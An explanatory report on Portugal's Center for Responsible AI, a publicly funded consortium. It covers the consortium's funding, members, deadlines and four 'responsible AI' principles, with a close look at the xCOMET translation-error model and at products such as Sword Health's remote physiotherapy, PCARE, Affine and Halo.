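# The products of Portugal's Center for Responsible AI

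## What was the Center for Responsible AI, and what did it promise to build?

The Center for Responsible AI is a Portuguese consortium of start-ups, research centres and large companies that set out in 2022 to build 21 artificial-intelligence products. About two thirds of its planned budget was public money, which the European Union gave its member states to recover from the Covid-19 pandemic. Unbabel, a company that combines machine translation with human editors, led the consortium at first. Sword Health, which sells digital physiotherapy, took over after the American company TransPerfect bought Unbabel's business in 2025. The members used "responsible AI" to mean, broadly, systems that are fairer, easier to explain, more private and more energy-efficient.

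A non-profit association is also called the Center for Responsible AI. Its chief executive, Paulo Dimas, was Unbabel's vice-president of innovation when the project began and now speaks for the consortium.

### Recovery money for business consortia

Portugal spends its share of the European money through the Recovery and Resilience Plan (PRR), which covers resilience, the climate transition and the digital transition. The Center's grant comes from Component 5 of the resilience dimension, which pays for business innovation, rather than from the digital dimension. According to the official call for ideas, COMPETE 2020's *Concurso Ideias C5 i01*, the component aims to make the economy more competitive through research, innovation and a more diversified and specialised industrial base. Its grants support "agendas", joint programmes in which companies and research bodies develop new products.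 Green Agendas differ from ordinary Mobilising Agendas only in that they must promote things like the circular economy. IAPMEI, the Portuguese agency for competitiveness and innovation, supervises the Center's agenda.

The consortium's promises reflected the fund's industrial purpose. Unbabel (2022) announced the project that November at Web Summit, a large technology conference in Lisbon. The members would invest €78 million and develop 21 new AI products, which would bring Portugal €250 million in exports by 2030. They would also create more than 210 highly qualified jobs and award 132 master's and doctoral degrees. None of these targets concerned how fair or explainable the products had to be. The announcement gave one example of what responsible AI was for: reducing translation errors in clinical documents, which could lower the risk to patients and speed up vaccine trials.

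The project sheet that members later had to publish sets slightly more modest goals. INESC-ID's version, *Center for Responsible AI*, dates from 2025 or later, since it lists Sword Health as the Center's leader. It gives an export goal of "more than" €217 million, along with about 215 jobs, 50 doctorates and 80 master's degrees. The members also committed to developing a way to certify the energy use of AI systems. Unbabel presented the Center in November 2022 as the largest consortium ever dedicated to responsible AI, but six months later called it "one of the largest".

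### Who took part

The launch list had 25 names on it, in four quite different roles.

| Role | Members in November 2022 |
|---|---|
| Builders of the products | Eleven start-ups: Unbabel, Feedzai, Sword Health, Apres, Automaise, Emotai, NeuralShift, Priberam, Visor.ai, YData, YooniK |
| Suppliers of research methods | Eight centres, spread over Lisbon, Porto and Coimbra: IST, IST-ID/ISR, IT, INESC-ID, the Champalimaud Foundation, FEUP, Fraunhofer Portugal AICOS, CISUC |
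| Adopters | BIAL (medicines), Centro Hospitalar de São João and Luz Saúde (hospitals), Grupo Pestana (hotels), Sonae (retail) |
| Legal partner | The law firm Vieira de Almeida (VdA) |

Two of the start-ups, Feedzai and Sword Health, were already unicorns, private companies worth more than a billion dollars. Feedzai makes software that detects fraud and financial crime. *Center for Responsible AI*, the summary on the government's spending portal, Mais Transparência, says the consortium would turn the smaller start-ups into unicorns too. It gives the large companies a "crucial role" in the commercial validation of the products, which means trying them out and establishing whether a business would want them. The large companies could also bring problems for the consortium to work on. António Portela, the chief executive of BIAL, said at the launch that the company would put its AI challenges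 to the start-ups and researchers in the hope of discovering medicines faster.

Some people were both builders and researchers. André Martins, for example, taught at the Lisbon engineering school IST, helped to lead the research at the telecommunications institute IT and was Unbabel's vice-president of AI research. The consortium intended this overlap because it wanted people as well as ideas to move from universities into companies.

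By May 2023, when the members appointed their governing bodies, Apres was no longer among them and ten start-ups remained, according to Unbabel's *Responsible artificial intelligence in Portugal appoints board* (2023). YooniK later changed its name to Youverse. The adopters' names also vary between lists, with Learning Health and Sonae MC on the 2023 list and Luz Saúde and Sonae on the others.

Feedzai's membership is harder to establish. It was on the launch list, and in 2023 two of its senior staff took seats on the Center's councils. *The Center for Responsible AI Project* (Henriques, Farinha and colleagues, 2024), a paper that Unbabel staff presented in June 2024, still lists it among the ten start-ups. In October 2025, the business newspaper ECO published a list of 12 consortium members that did not include Feedzai (ECO News, *Sword Health proposed to take over leadership of Unbabel’s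 AI consortium*, 2025).

The omission alone proves little, because ECO's list leaves out half the consortium. It omits VdA, although VdA's *Ficha Projeto AI* puts the firm's grant at €518,964. It also omits YData, which published its own project sheet as a beneficiary, *Center for Responsible AI*.

Payment records give a stronger reason to doubt that Feedzai's money came from this grant. According to Mais Transparência's *Feedzai*, the company has received money for only one PRR project, which the page does not name. That project's €6.16 million had been paid in full by February 2026. ECO, using data from the same portal, reported the consortium's three largest recipients as of August 2025, and the third was Priberam with €2.38 million. If Feedzai's money came from this grant, it had received no more than Priberam by August and then got at least €3.78 million in about six months. That would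 be three quarters of the increase in payments to the whole consortium between August 2025 and May 2026, which was only about €5 million. Spending by county is weaker evidence for the same conclusion, since the portal assigns just €2.28 million of the Center's grant to Coimbra, where Feedzai has its headquarters.

So the €6.16 million most likely paid for another project, and Feedzai was probably a member of the consortium but not funded to build any of its products. Feedzai kept its ties to the Center. Its chief science officer, Pedro Bizarro, gave a keynote at the Center's forum in November 2025, according to Feedzai's *News*.

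### How a product pod was meant to work

The consortium organised its product work into "product pods", small teams that each brought together a start-up, one or more research centres and a likely user to work on a single product. Henriques and colleagues describe the method in general terms and name one pod, Unbabel's "Translation for High Risk Content".

The start-up first brings a problem that keeps it out of a market. In a translation pod, the problem is that nobody can rely on machine translation in fields where a single critical error is intolerable. A research centre then takes up the part that the start-up cannot solve with existing techniques, such as how to find translation errors automatically. (Unbabel and university researchers published a method for this, xCOMET, which evaluates a translation by detecting its errors in detail.) The start-up builds the result into a product,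 and an adopter, perhaps a drug company with clinical documents to translate, tries it on real work. The adopter reports what it learns to the start-up, and the next research problem comes out of that. The Center's leaders called this a "virtuous circle".

The pods were meant to turn research into usable products faster by letting the start-up choose the problem. Engineers often rate a technology's maturity on a scale of readiness levels from 1, a basic principle, to 9, a system that works in ordinary use. University research tends to stop near the bottom of the scale, while companies usually prefer to buy near the top. However, adopters inside the consortium had signed up to test products, so a successful trial with Sonae or BIAL is weaker evidence of demand than a sale to a company with no stake in the project.

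Not all the research was tied to a pod. A second stream of projects took on harder questions that might have no immediate market. INESC-ID's *Center for Responsible AI*, the Lisbon research centre's web page on the project, sorts them into five areas:

- **Energy-efficient and sustainable AI:** methods that need less energy and less data.
- **Privacy-preserving AI:** systems that comply with data policies and can compute on confidential information without exposing it.
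- **Transparent, fair and explainable AI:** ways to make a complex model's decisions understandable, including to people who are not experts.
- **Language technologies and embodied interaction:** dependable language and vision systems for settings where people and machines work side by side.
- **Multilingual conversational AI:** dialogue systems, mainly for customer service, that cross language barriers and keep track of context.

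The first three areas correspond to the consortium's idea of responsibility. The last two are closer to ordinary product research in language technology, which was Unbabel's business. None of the five areas is a product, and they are different from the pods, of which there were 18 by mid-2024.

### What the public paid for

The €78 million figure given at the launch was the total investment that the members planned, and the grant covers only part of it. In a notice about joining the consortium, INESC-ID mistakenly attributed the whole €78 million to the PRR. The total in the project sheets was €77.3 million while Unbabel led and €77.7 million under Sword Health. The grant is €51.49 million according to the government's portal, all of it non-repayable, so the members had to find roughly €26 million themselves. The state had paid out €42.71 million of the grant by May 2026.

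They contributed at different rates. According to ECO, Sword Health planned to invest €17 million and expected a grant of €8.4 million, so public money would cover about half. VdA's grant covers about three quarters of the €685,312 the firm planned to spend.

Although the grant is described as "non-repayable", a company that fails to finish its work has to return the money. IAPMEI checks whether the members have completed the work, which is counted in units that the PRR calls PPS, for "product, process or service". The consortium had to deliver 21 of them, which is why the announcement refers to "21 AI products". Unbabel was responsible for four of the 21 and was entitled to €14.8 million for them, more than a quarter of the whole grant, according to Essential Business' *Investment agency probes Unbabel over €13.3 million funding*.

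A PPS can be a process or a service as well as a product, and the project paper suggests that it did not have to be entirely new. Unbabel's announcement had promised 21 "new" products, but Henriques and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the Center aimed to "create or leverage" more than 20. Leveraging a product means building on one that already exists, so a start-up could presumably add a feature from the research to something it was already selling and count the result. This wording is a reason not to read the number 21 as a count of inventions, although a two-page conference paper does not bind IAPMEI. The consortium's own count is also imprecise. In July 2026, Dimas spoke of "around 18 products" with direct applications and listed an energy-efficiency tool separately, in Lusa's *AI consortium has 18 products, expects to bill €39M in 2027* (2026).

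### The deadlines

The project officially began on 1 October 2021, more than a year before it was announced, and was to end on 31 December 2025. When the governing bodies took office in 2023, Unbabel was still promising all 21 products "by 2025". Spending was slow in the early years. Henriques and colleagues reported that €19 million, about a quarter of the total, had been invested by mid-2024, with 18 months to go.

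The extension came from a change to the national plan. In April 2025, The Portugal News (2025) reported that Brussels had approved a revised PRR with a deadline of 30 June 2026, and that IAPMEI had begun to reschedule the agendas to match. The Center's end date moved to the same day, which gave its members six more months. They could not count on much more time. LNEG's *Reprogramming the PRR* explains that Portugal had to carry out the entire PRR by August 2026, and in March 2026 the government was already asking Brussels for further adjustments to meet that date. Unbabel had set the export target for 2030, four years after the consortium's last day to finish a product under the grant.

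## What did "responsible AI" mean in these products?

The members never settled on one list of what made an AI product responsible. At the launch in November 2022, Unbabel spoke of technologies "such as fairness, explainability, and sustainability". Six months later, it added privacy and dropped the "such as". But in INESC-ID's *PRR Projects*, from 2025, Bruno Martins, who coordinates INESC-ID's part in the project, gave the original three as the project's fundamental principles, even though a team at INESC-ID was working on privacy.

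The fullest statement of aims is *NextGenAI*, a web page about the project by the language-technology company Priberam. It defines fairness as detecting and reducing bias and other harm to protected groups. Explainable systems explain their decisions to people and also learn from those people. Sustainable systems are efficient, easy to maintain and run on energy-efficient cloud computing. Privacy appears only in a catch-all aim at the end, alongside digital transformation and access to information. Priberam set no numerical limit or target for these aims, such as the largest acceptable gap between two groups or an amount of energy to save.

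Explainability has by far the most detailed public evidence behind it, because researchers published a method, with test results, and credited the Center's grant.

### Explainability: finding the errors in a translation

Henriques and colleagues name only one pod, Unbabel's "Translation for High Risk Content". It deals with the problem that machine translation reads fluently even when it is wrong. A human editor who isn't shown where the mistakes are has to check every sentence against the original, which removes much of the saving from using machine translation.

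*xCOMET* (Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that looks for translation errors. Four of the six authors worked at Unbabel. The paper lists the Center's grant by number alongside other European and Portuguese research funds, so the recovery money paid for only part of the work. Neither this paper nor the one by Henriques and colleagues states that the high-risk product runs on xCOMET, but the model is the most likely candidate for the part that finds errors, since Unbabel developed it under the same project for the same problem.

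Most earlier models of this type, including Unbabel's own COMET, gave each translated sentence a single quality score, which does not show an editor which words are wrong. xCOMET gives a score too, but it also labels every fragment of the translation as correct or as a minor, major or critical error. It joins neighbouring faulty fragments into one error and gives that error the most severe grade among them. The grades come from Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme in which professional translators highlight errors by hand.

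xCOMET can compare a translation with the original text, with a reference translation by a human, or with both. For a product, the first option matters most, because a customer who already had a human translation would not need a machine one.

The researchers started from XLM-R, an existing multilingual language model, and made two versions. XL has 3.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and XXL has 10.7 billion. They trained each version in three phases:

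1. The model learned to predict overall quality from about a million human ratings in 36 language pairs.
2. It learned to mark errors from about 176,000 examples in 14 language pairs. At this stage the error labels carried 98.3% of the weight in the quantity that training tries to minimise.
3. It trained on about 25,000 examples of especially high quality, with the weight of the error labels cut to 5.5%, so that its overall scores would not get worse.

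Critical errors are rare in professionally annotated translations, so the researchers created some to train xCOMET. For example, they replaced a translation with an unrelated sentence or repeated a few of its words up to ten times. The rest of the training data came from public collections, mostly from WMT, an annual machine-translation competition. They did not train xCOMET specifically on clinical documents.

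#### From marked errors to a score

A simple formula from MQM turns the marked errors into a number:

penalty = minor errors + 5 × major errors + 10 × critical errors

score = (25 − penalty) ÷ 25

A translation without errors scores 1. A penalty of 25 or more gives a score of 0.

Suppose a Portuguese leaflet tells patients to take 5 mg of a medicine once a day, but the English version reads "Take 50 mg of the medicament once a day." The wrong dose is a critical error, and the stilted word "medicament" is a minor one. The penalty is 10 + 1 = 11, and the score is 14 ÷ 25 = 0.56.

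But the number is a poor guide to how dangerous a translation is. Ten minor errors lower it as much as one critical error, so a clumsy but harmless translation and one that contains a tenfold overdose can both score 0.6. When a reference translation is available, the formula supplies only two ninths of xCOMET's final score. The other seven ninths come from three estimates that the model makes directly, without counting errors. If each of those were 0.9 for the leaflet, the final score would be about 0.82. An editor who looked only at that total, and not at the error marked on "50 mg", could pass the sentence as good.

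A mark shows where an error is and how serious it is. It doesn't show the correct dose, the kind of mistake, or why the translation system made it. It also doesn't show why xCOMET marked the error, since xCOMET is itself a large neural network whose workings are hard to follow.

The marks account for a good part of xCOMET's direct estimates. In the XXL version, those estimates had correlations of 0.77 to 0.82 with the score computed from the marks, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Nothing in the design forced the two to agree, and the researchers suspect they do because both come from the same underlying model. The marks are a narrower kind of explanation than Priberam's aim of systems that explain their decisions to people, but an editor can act on them.

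#### How well it worked

The main test used news translations from WMT's 2022 competition, from Chinese into English and from English into German and Russian. Guerreiro and colleagues compared xCOMET's ranking of translations with professional annotators' ranking. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none, xCOMET-XXL averaged 0.432. MetricX, which won the 2022 competition, averaged 0.421, and the older COMET averaged 0.361. A method that asked GPT-4 for a score did worse on single sentences, at 0.354, but was slightly more accurate than xCOMET-XXL at deciding which of two translation systems was better overall.

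The marks were much less accurate. The usual measure, F1, combines the share of marked text that is wrong with the share of wrong text that the model marks. XXL scored 0.280 out of 1 with a reference translation and 0.255 without one, while GPT-4 scored 0.262. A score near 1 is unrealistic because annotators disagree about where an error begins and ends, but 0.280 still means that xCOMET's marks often differed from the professionals'. The test also counted critical errors as major ones, so it didn't measure how well xCOMET told the two apart.

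A second experiment is more relevant to high-risk text. The researchers took English translations in which xCOMET had marked no errors, inserted an error in each and ran the model again. The table shows how often XXL still marked no errors.

| Planted error | Missed, Chinese to English | Missed, Hebrew to English |
|---|---|---|
| Extra text | 10.7% | 7.35% |
| Changed negation | 0.20% | 4.90% |
| Words replaced with plausible alternatives | 17.0% | 3.92% |
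| Changed number | 2.88% | 0.00% |
| Changed name | 6.94% | 7.01% |

A wrong dose is a changed number, one of the types of error that xCOMET caught most reliably, but it still missed about one in 35 changed numbers in translations from Chinese. That is a good result for a tool that directs an editor's attention, but not good enough to replace the editor where a single critical error is unacceptable. The test also used planted errors in non-clinical texts, so a hospital or drug company could not assume the same rates for its own documents.

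xCOMET did well on hallucinations, translations whose content has come loose from the original. On a German–English test set of more than 3,400 translations, XXL gave over 90% of the completely detached ones a score below 10 out of 100.

These results are now three years old. *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of a newer round of the WMT competition. xCOMET narrowly beat GPT-4 at marking errors, but that was the version available in October 2023, and far stronger language models have appeared since. The 2023 figures show that the method worked, but they are no longer evidence that it is the best.

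### Fairness: whose errors count

Bruno Martins defined fairness as ensuring "no discrimination towards groups of people". The need for it was obvious for two members, Feedzai and Youverse, because Feedzai's software decides which payments and customers look fraudulent and Youverse's uses face recognition to check people's identity.

Overall accuracy can hide unfairness in such systems. If a bank screens 10,000 honest applicants under 50 and 10,000 over 50, and its fraud detector wrongly blocks 200 of the younger group and 500 of the older, the false-positive rates are 2% and 5%. An honest older person is then two and a half times as likely to lose access to an account. The bank could narrow the gap by being more lenient with older applicants, but that might let more fraud through.

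In 2022, Feedzai's researchers published FairGBM, a method for handling this trade-off. It builds a model out of many small decision trees, each correcting the mistakes of earlier trees, and lets the user limit how far error rates may differ between groups. When the model exceeds the limit during training, a penalty grows and pushes later trees to reduce the difference. Error counts change in jumps, which this kind of training can't handle, so the method uses a smooth approximation instead.

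FairGBM is better evidence of Feedzai's expertise than of the consortium's work, because Feedzai probably received no money from the Center's grant. Feedzai did have a say in the Center's research through Pedro Saleiro, Feedzai's director of AI research, who joined the Scientific Council in 2023.

A face recognition system can reject the right person or accept the wrong one. A fairness test would measure both error rates separately for people of different skin tones, sexes and ages. Henriques and colleagues report no such rates for Youverse or anyone else, though a company may well have published its own tests. Fairness remained a shared aim of the 21 products, but they had no common way to measure it.

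### Privacy: using data without exposing people

Privacy was added to the list in 2023. It suited the members' business because hospitals, banks and shops hold the data that AI companies want to learn from, and European law restricts its use. According to INESC-ID, a team under Arlindo Oliveira was looking for a balance between protecting data and "leveraging customer insights in a competitive landscape". This description treats privacy as something to trade against commercial value, which is probably realistic, but it doesn't specify how much loss of privacy would be acceptable.

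YData's approach is to generate synthetic data. A generator is trained on a table of real records, such as the ages, diagnoses and treatments of a hospital's patients, and learns how the columns vary together. It produces new rows that follow the same patterns but don't describe any particular person. A start-up could train a model on these rows without receiving the real records.

The privacy of synthetic data depends on the generator. If only one patient in the table is 97 years old and has a rare disease, a generator that copies its source too closely may reproduce that patient almost exactly. Testers can check for this by trying to work out from the synthetic rows whether a given person was in the original table. They also need to check that the data are still useful, usually by training one model on real rows and another on synthetic rows, then testing both on real cases. Privacy and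 usefulness conflict because a medical model often most needs to learn the rare details that identify people. A claim that a synthetic dataset is private means little without the results of both tests, and the consortium's general accounts of its work include neither.

### Sustainability: energy and the missing yardstick

Sustainability came with the most concrete promise, an energy certification that INESC-ID (2026) still listed among the project's goals. Lusa reported that the energy-efficiency tool Dimas counted separately from the other products in July 2026 is called Green Score. Green Score is very likely the promised certificate, or the basis for one, although Dimas did not explain how it calculates a score.

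The calculation matters because Martins's definition requires using less energy "without compromising performance". Suppose one model uses 10 watt-hours to translate a thousand sentences and another uses 4 but makes slightly more errors. Which is greener depends on whether the extra errors are acceptable and whether someone has to correct them, which takes time and electricity. A certificate would therefore have to specify the task, the hardware and a minimum quality. It would also have to specify whether to count the energy used to train the model or only the energy used to run it.

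xCOMET is a convenient example, even though Guerreiro and colleagues did not measure its energy use. The XL version has about a third of XXL's parameters and should need much less computing for each sentence. In the ranking test it scored 0.420 against XXL's 0.432, and it missed 3.19% of the changed numbers in translations from Chinese against 2.88%. For many customers the smaller model would be the more sustainable choice at almost no cost. In a clinical setting, someone would have to decide whether the extra missed numbers were worth the saving.

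Paolo Romano's team at INESC-ID worked on the computing side of the problem, using what the centre calls system-level optimisation, cloud-level optimisation and self-adaptation. Broadly, these mean using each machine more efficiently, renting the right machines, and letting software adjust its own settings as conditions change. In its account of the work, INESC-ID does not name any product that used the results or say how much energy they saved.

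### Who checked the claims

The Center had an Ethics Council from May 2023. Its three members were Virginia Dignum, a professor of AI and ethics; Pedro Conceição of the United Nations Development Programme; and Helena Moniz, president of the European Association for Machine Translation. Dignum and Conceição came from outside the consortium. Moniz was less independent, since she signed the 2024 project paper as a member of Unbabel's team. The consortium's start-ups, research centres and companies also helped elect the council. Unbabel's announcement mentioned no power to test a product, delay it or publish an opinion on it.

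The Center also tried to influence the rules that its products would have to follow. The Center for Responsible AI's *EU AI Act Position Letter* responded to the version of the law that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023. On the environment, the Center wanted tougher rules, with obligations for all the AI systems that the Act covered, not only for the riskiest ones. Elsewhere it mostly asked for lighter ones:

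- Companies should be able to run limited tests of high-risk products in controlled real-world conditions, which the Parliament's text prohibited.
- Open-source developers should be free to build foundation models, the large general models underneath many AI products, without restriction.
- Start-ups and research centres should get exceptions from some of the safeguards for foundation models, because collecting enough human feedback would cost them too much.
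- Developers should not have to publish summaries of the copyrighted works in their training data. They would document their checks and face possible audits instead.

There are reasonable arguments for each request; early trials with users, for instance, help companies find faults. But several members were building products for hospitals and patients, where the strictest rules were likely to apply, so the letter is evidence of the consortium's interests as well as its principles. The final Act, adopted by the EU in 2024, allows real-world testing under conditions and keeps the duty to summarise training data. Dimas was still calling for more pragmatic rules in October 2026, according to Jornal de Negócios' *Criar um organismo internacional para supervisionar a IA será "muito difícil"* (2026).

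BridgeAI, a separate one-year project to help Portugal apply the AI Act, came closest to examining the products. The national science foundation, FCT, gave it €40,000. *The BridgeAI Project* (Moniz, Lamego and colleagues, 2024) describes a plan in which one working group would write case studies of the Center's products and a second would use them to decide what a practical risk-assessment tool should contain. Other groups would cover ethics, standards, training and foreign regulation. Unbabel, Priberam and Sword Health were among the companies that supplied cases, according to INESC-ID's *Bridge AI is at full speed*.

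The case studies were meant to inform the tool and the project's advice to the government. The plan didn't call for the working groups to pass or fail a product. The project also had little independence from the products' builders. Seven of the nine people who signed the plan worked at Unbabel, and Moniz, who led the project, sat on the Center's Ethics Council. Some of BridgeAI's partners were more independent, including the telecommunications regulator Anacom, the testing and certification company SGS and the Alan Turing Institute in Britain.

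The consortium later produced its own assessment method. *Beyond the AI Act* (2026), by the Center for Responsible AI and VdA, is a legal and ethical guide with 52 questions for organisations about developing, selling and using AI. It covers privacy and environmental impact, as well as matters outside the four properties, such as cybersecurity, human oversight and accessibility. For each risk, the organisation rates the likelihood on a four-step scale from "rare" to "highly likely" and the severity from "low" to "very high". A matrix combines the two ratings into a risk score, and the organisation writes down how it will reduce the risk.

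A company fills in these checklists itself, so they can improve its decisions, but they don't give customers independent proof. The guide came out in July 2026, just after the deadline for finishing the products, although the research for it had begun earlier.

In an outside audit, someone without a stake in a product would test it against a stated standard and publish the result. Neither Henriques and colleagues nor INESC-ID mention one for any of the products. xCOMET has come closest, because its developers tested it on public data and released the models, so other researchers can repeat the work. But this only checks the method. A customer of "Translation for High Risk Content" would still need to know how often the finished service, with its human editors, lets a critical error through.

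## What were the other products, and how do they work?

Together, Henriques and colleagues, INESC-ID, and Lusa's interviews with Dimas identify six of the consortium's products. The table lists the latest stage each product has reached, according to public evidence.

| Product | Maker | Sector | Purpose | Last documented status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote physiotherapy | Sword Health | Health | Guide and correct exercises at home | On prescription in the national health service since June 2026 |
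| PCARE | Priberam | Health | Help doctors code records and write notes | In use at São João hospital, July 2026 |
| Affine | NeuralShift | Law | Speed up legal work | Maker's revenue growing, July 2026 |
| Halo | Unbabel | Health | Let people who cannot speak hold a conversation | On trial with families, early 2025 |
| Translation for High Risk Content | Unbabel | Life sciences | Translate texts in which a critical error is intolerable | In development, June 2024 |
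| Green Score | Not stated | Any | Assess the energy efficiency of AI models | Developed by July 2026 |

That leaves 15 of the promised 21 products unidentified, or 16 if Green Score was not one of the 21. In 2024, Henriques and colleagues linked to a product list on the consortium's website, but they named only the translation service.

Some of the others may not look like products. Lexology (2025) describes Iakovina Kindylidi, a lawyer at VdA, as a "product owner" for something VdA had to deliver to the Center. This could be the 52-question guide to using AI that VdA wrote with the Center.

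### Sword Health's remote physiotherapy

Sword Health replaces visits to a physiotherapy clinic with exercise at home. The patient first answers questions about their symptoms, which a physiotherapist and a clinical team use to draw up a plan, according to Sword Health. The company then sends the patient a kit. During each session, software follows the patient's movements and corrects them as they happen. A patient who stops halfway when raising an arm to shoulder height, for example, could find out immediately rather than at the next appointment. The physiotherapist tracks the patient's progress and adjusts the plan.

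Software monitors the routine sessions, so each physiotherapist can presumably look after more people, and patients don't have to wait for a free slot in a clinic. Dimas told Lusa that about 200 patients had used the service in a pilot at São João hospital while recovering at home from surgery or a stroke. Their wait for physiotherapy was 97% shorter than before. The consortium then extended the pilot to the Cova da Beira health unit, where some patients had faced a two-year wait and could now start within 10 days.

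These figures come from real use. A 97% cut would turn a one-year wait into 11 days, but Dimas didn't say how long São João's patients had waited before, or how the hospital chose the 200. The Cova da Beira comparison starts from some of the longest waits, so it probably overstates the typical improvement.

Dimas also said that the São João patients were the first in Portugal to have access to remote rehabilitation. This is wrong, at least as a general claim. According to Comércio e Notícias, a hospital in Caldas da Rainha had offered it since 2020 with another company, Clynx Health. Sword itself had an earlier hospital partner in Leiria, according to CompassList's *SWORD Health*.

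#### The national agreement

In February 2026, a government order opened the national health service (SNS) to remote physiotherapy with certified medical devices. Sword announced its agreement with the SNS that June. Family doctors and other SNS doctors can now prescribe the programme, and patients pay nothing, according to Tek Notícias' *Fisioterapia remota com IA da Sword Health chega ao SNS* (2026). A prescription lasts 12 months. Doctors can prescribe another programme within that time if the patient needs treatment for a different part of the body, according to Sword Health's *Rehabilitation for your patients*.

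Sword Health's announcement, *Sword partners with Portugal's NHS*, repeats the 97% figure as a forecast of how much waits to begin treatment will fall. It also projects that the state will save around 45% compared with conventional care. The 97% may have come from the São João pilot, but the pilot is a weak basis for a national forecast. Its patients were recovering from surgery or strokes, while the agreement covers problems such as back pain, shoulder pain and sprains. Starting treatment quickly is also much easier for 200 people than for a whole country.

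Sword says the agreement makes its service available to more than 10 million people. That is roughly the population of Portugal, so the figure includes everyone who could get a prescription, whether or not they have had one.

Remote rehabilitation is needed because a third of the country has no physical medicine and rehabilitation unit, according to RTP's *Telemedicina procura responder a vazio de Reabilitação* (2026). Rocha (2026) reported in *Reabilitação do pavimento pélvico da tecnológica Sword passa a ser prescrita* that the SNS extended the agreement in October to Sword's pelvic floor programme, which doctors can prescribe for endometriosis or after childbirth. A rival, DyCare, will also treat SNS patients remotely with AI, according to Cotrim (2026) in *Clínicas de reabilitação DyCare vão tratar doentes do SNS à distância*.

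#### Do patients recover better?

A shorter wait doesn't show that the treatment works as well as a clinic. Showing that requires comparing how well patients move and how much pain they have after each kind of treatment. Sword cites 58 peer-reviewed clinical studies, some of which make this comparison. *Digital Versus Conventional Rehabilitation After Total Hip Arthroplasty*, by Dias Correia, Nogueira and colleagues, compared the two after hip replacements. A related study of knee replacements, in the same Porto hospital repository, found better results with Sword's programme than with conventional rehabilitation in the short and medium term, and found that the programme needed far less staff time.

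This evidence is encouraging, but it comes largely from the company. Six of the hip study's twelve authors worked at Sword, and a seventh, Virgílio Bento, founded it. The study was also a small pilot at a single centre. Results after joint surgery may not carry over to back pain or strokes. Dimas reported no clinical results from São João or Cova da Beira.

The hip and knee studies also predate the consortium. Sword was already selling remote physiotherapy in several countries before the project began, so the Center clearly "leveraged" this product rather than created it. The pilots helped bring it into Portuguese public hospitals. It is less clear which parts of the technology the recovery money paid for.

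### PCARE, Priberam's tool for medical records

When a patient leaves hospital, someone has to translate the medical record into standard codes. The coder reads the discharge note, test results and any surgical reports, then looks up each diagnosis in ICD-10, an international classification of diseases. A patient admitted with pneumonia who also has high blood pressure might get the codes J18.9 and I10. Hospitals use the codes for statistics and payment, so a mistake can distort both.

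The work needs judgement as well as a good memory for codes. A note that reads "chest X-ray to rule out pneumonia" means that pneumonia is only suspected, so the coder has to find out from another document whether the X-ray confirmed it.

PCARE, which Priberam also calls Priberam Care, has a component that helps doctors find the documents relevant to coding a case, according to Priberam's *Bring the focus back to your patients*. Two other components help with discharge notes and let doctors concentrate on the patient during a consultation. INESC-ID worked with Priberam on the automated handling of medical records.

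PCARE's best-documented responsible-AI feature is privacy. A clinic can run all the models on its own computers, so it doesn't have to send records to OpenAI or another outside provider. Clinics without the equipment can have Priberam host the models. Priberam also lists sustainability, explainability and fairness as principles behind the product, but gives no test results for them.

Dimas told Lusa that PCARE was already in use at São João and had increased doctors' productivity by 100%, a figure he applied only to coding clinical records. A 100% gain means each record takes half as long to code, so a doctor who spent a tenth of the week coding would save a twentieth of the week. Priberam estimates that doctors spend about 45% of their time on electronic records, but coding is only part of that.

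Dimas didn't say how many doctors or records the comparison covered. More importantly, he didn't report whether the codes were as accurate as before. A doctor could double the number of records coded per hour by accepting whatever the software suggested, and the hospital would have to correct the mistakes later. The 100% figure from one hospital is promising, but without an error rate it doesn't show that the tool improved the work.

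### Affine, NeuralShift's legal assistant

INESC-ID describes Affine as a product for streamlining legal work and says its own research on legal language was critical to it. ELLIS Unit Lisbon, a machine-learning research group with ties to the Center, briefly describes an AI tool that finds relevant legal information quickly and analyses it in a structured way. This seems to be the same product.

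NeuralShift's exact method is not public. Legal assistants of this kind usually search a collection of laws and court decisions, then pass the most relevant passages to a language model, which writes an answer with references. For example, a lawyer who asks how much notice a landlord must give would get a short answer with links to the relevant articles of law. A language model that answers from memory may cite a repealed law or invent a case. Searching first reduces this risk, but the answer can still be wrong if the search misses a relevant court decision.

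According to Dimas, the involvement of the law firm VdA established trust in the technology, which allowed NeuralShift to expand across the country and work with INESC-ID. A large firm's support would plausibly reassure other lawyers, but VdA was a paid member of the consortium, so it was not an independent judge. Neither Dimas nor INESC-ID reports how often the tool's answers are right.

There is better evidence that people will pay for it. Dimas told Lusa in July 2026 that NeuralShift was growing tenfold a year and was on its way to €1 million in annual turnover. He presented this as the success of a product that had "basically started" at the Center. Tenfold growth is easier from a small base, and a company that reaches €1 million at that rate had a turnover of only €100,000 the year before.

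The grant is larger than the turnover Dimas expected. Mais Transparência's *Beneficiary form* for NeuralShift lists €1.21 million for a single PRR project, of which the company had received about €938,000 by August 2026. It isn't unusual for a young company's grant to exceed its turnover, but NeuralShift will have to show that it can keep growing without the grant.

### Halo, for people who cannot speak

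Unbabel first designed Halo for people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually takes away the ability to move and speak. Many patients communicate with an eye tracker, a camera that lets them choose letters on a screen with their eyes. Typing this way is slow, and users have to recalibrate the device when the light changes.

#### One conversation, step by step

Farinha (2025), in *Augmenting Human Communication with AI*, gives an example in which someone asks a Halo user whether they need help, and the user asks for a strawberry milkshake. Catarina Farinha worked on Halo at Unbabel. Together with Mindstone's *Halo*, a transcript of a talk by one of the team, her slides make it possible to follow the exchange:

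1. A phone app hears the question and turns it into text.
2. Halo searches a store of information about the user, such as preferences, relationships and past conversations, for anything that bears on the question.
3. A language model receives the question and this information, and writes several possible replies. Farinha calls this personalised system an "AI persona".
4. The user hears the suggestions through headphones and chooses the milkshake by moving an eyebrow. Sensors in a headband pick up the electrical activity of the muscle.
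5. The app speaks the sentence in a copy of the user's own voice.

The persona starts with a questionnaire, past conversations and information from family and therapists. Relatives can add to it later. The voice needs only a short recording, such as an old WhatsApp message.

Halo's team first tried reading brain activity but found the signal too noisy to control, so they turned to muscles. The headband works as a switch, and the language model supplies the words. Some of the publicity, however, made Halo sound like mind-reading. DailyAI published *Unbabel’s AI tool makes telepathic communication possible*, and Unbabel's chief executive, Vasco Pedro, told The VC Corner that the device translated signals from the brain.

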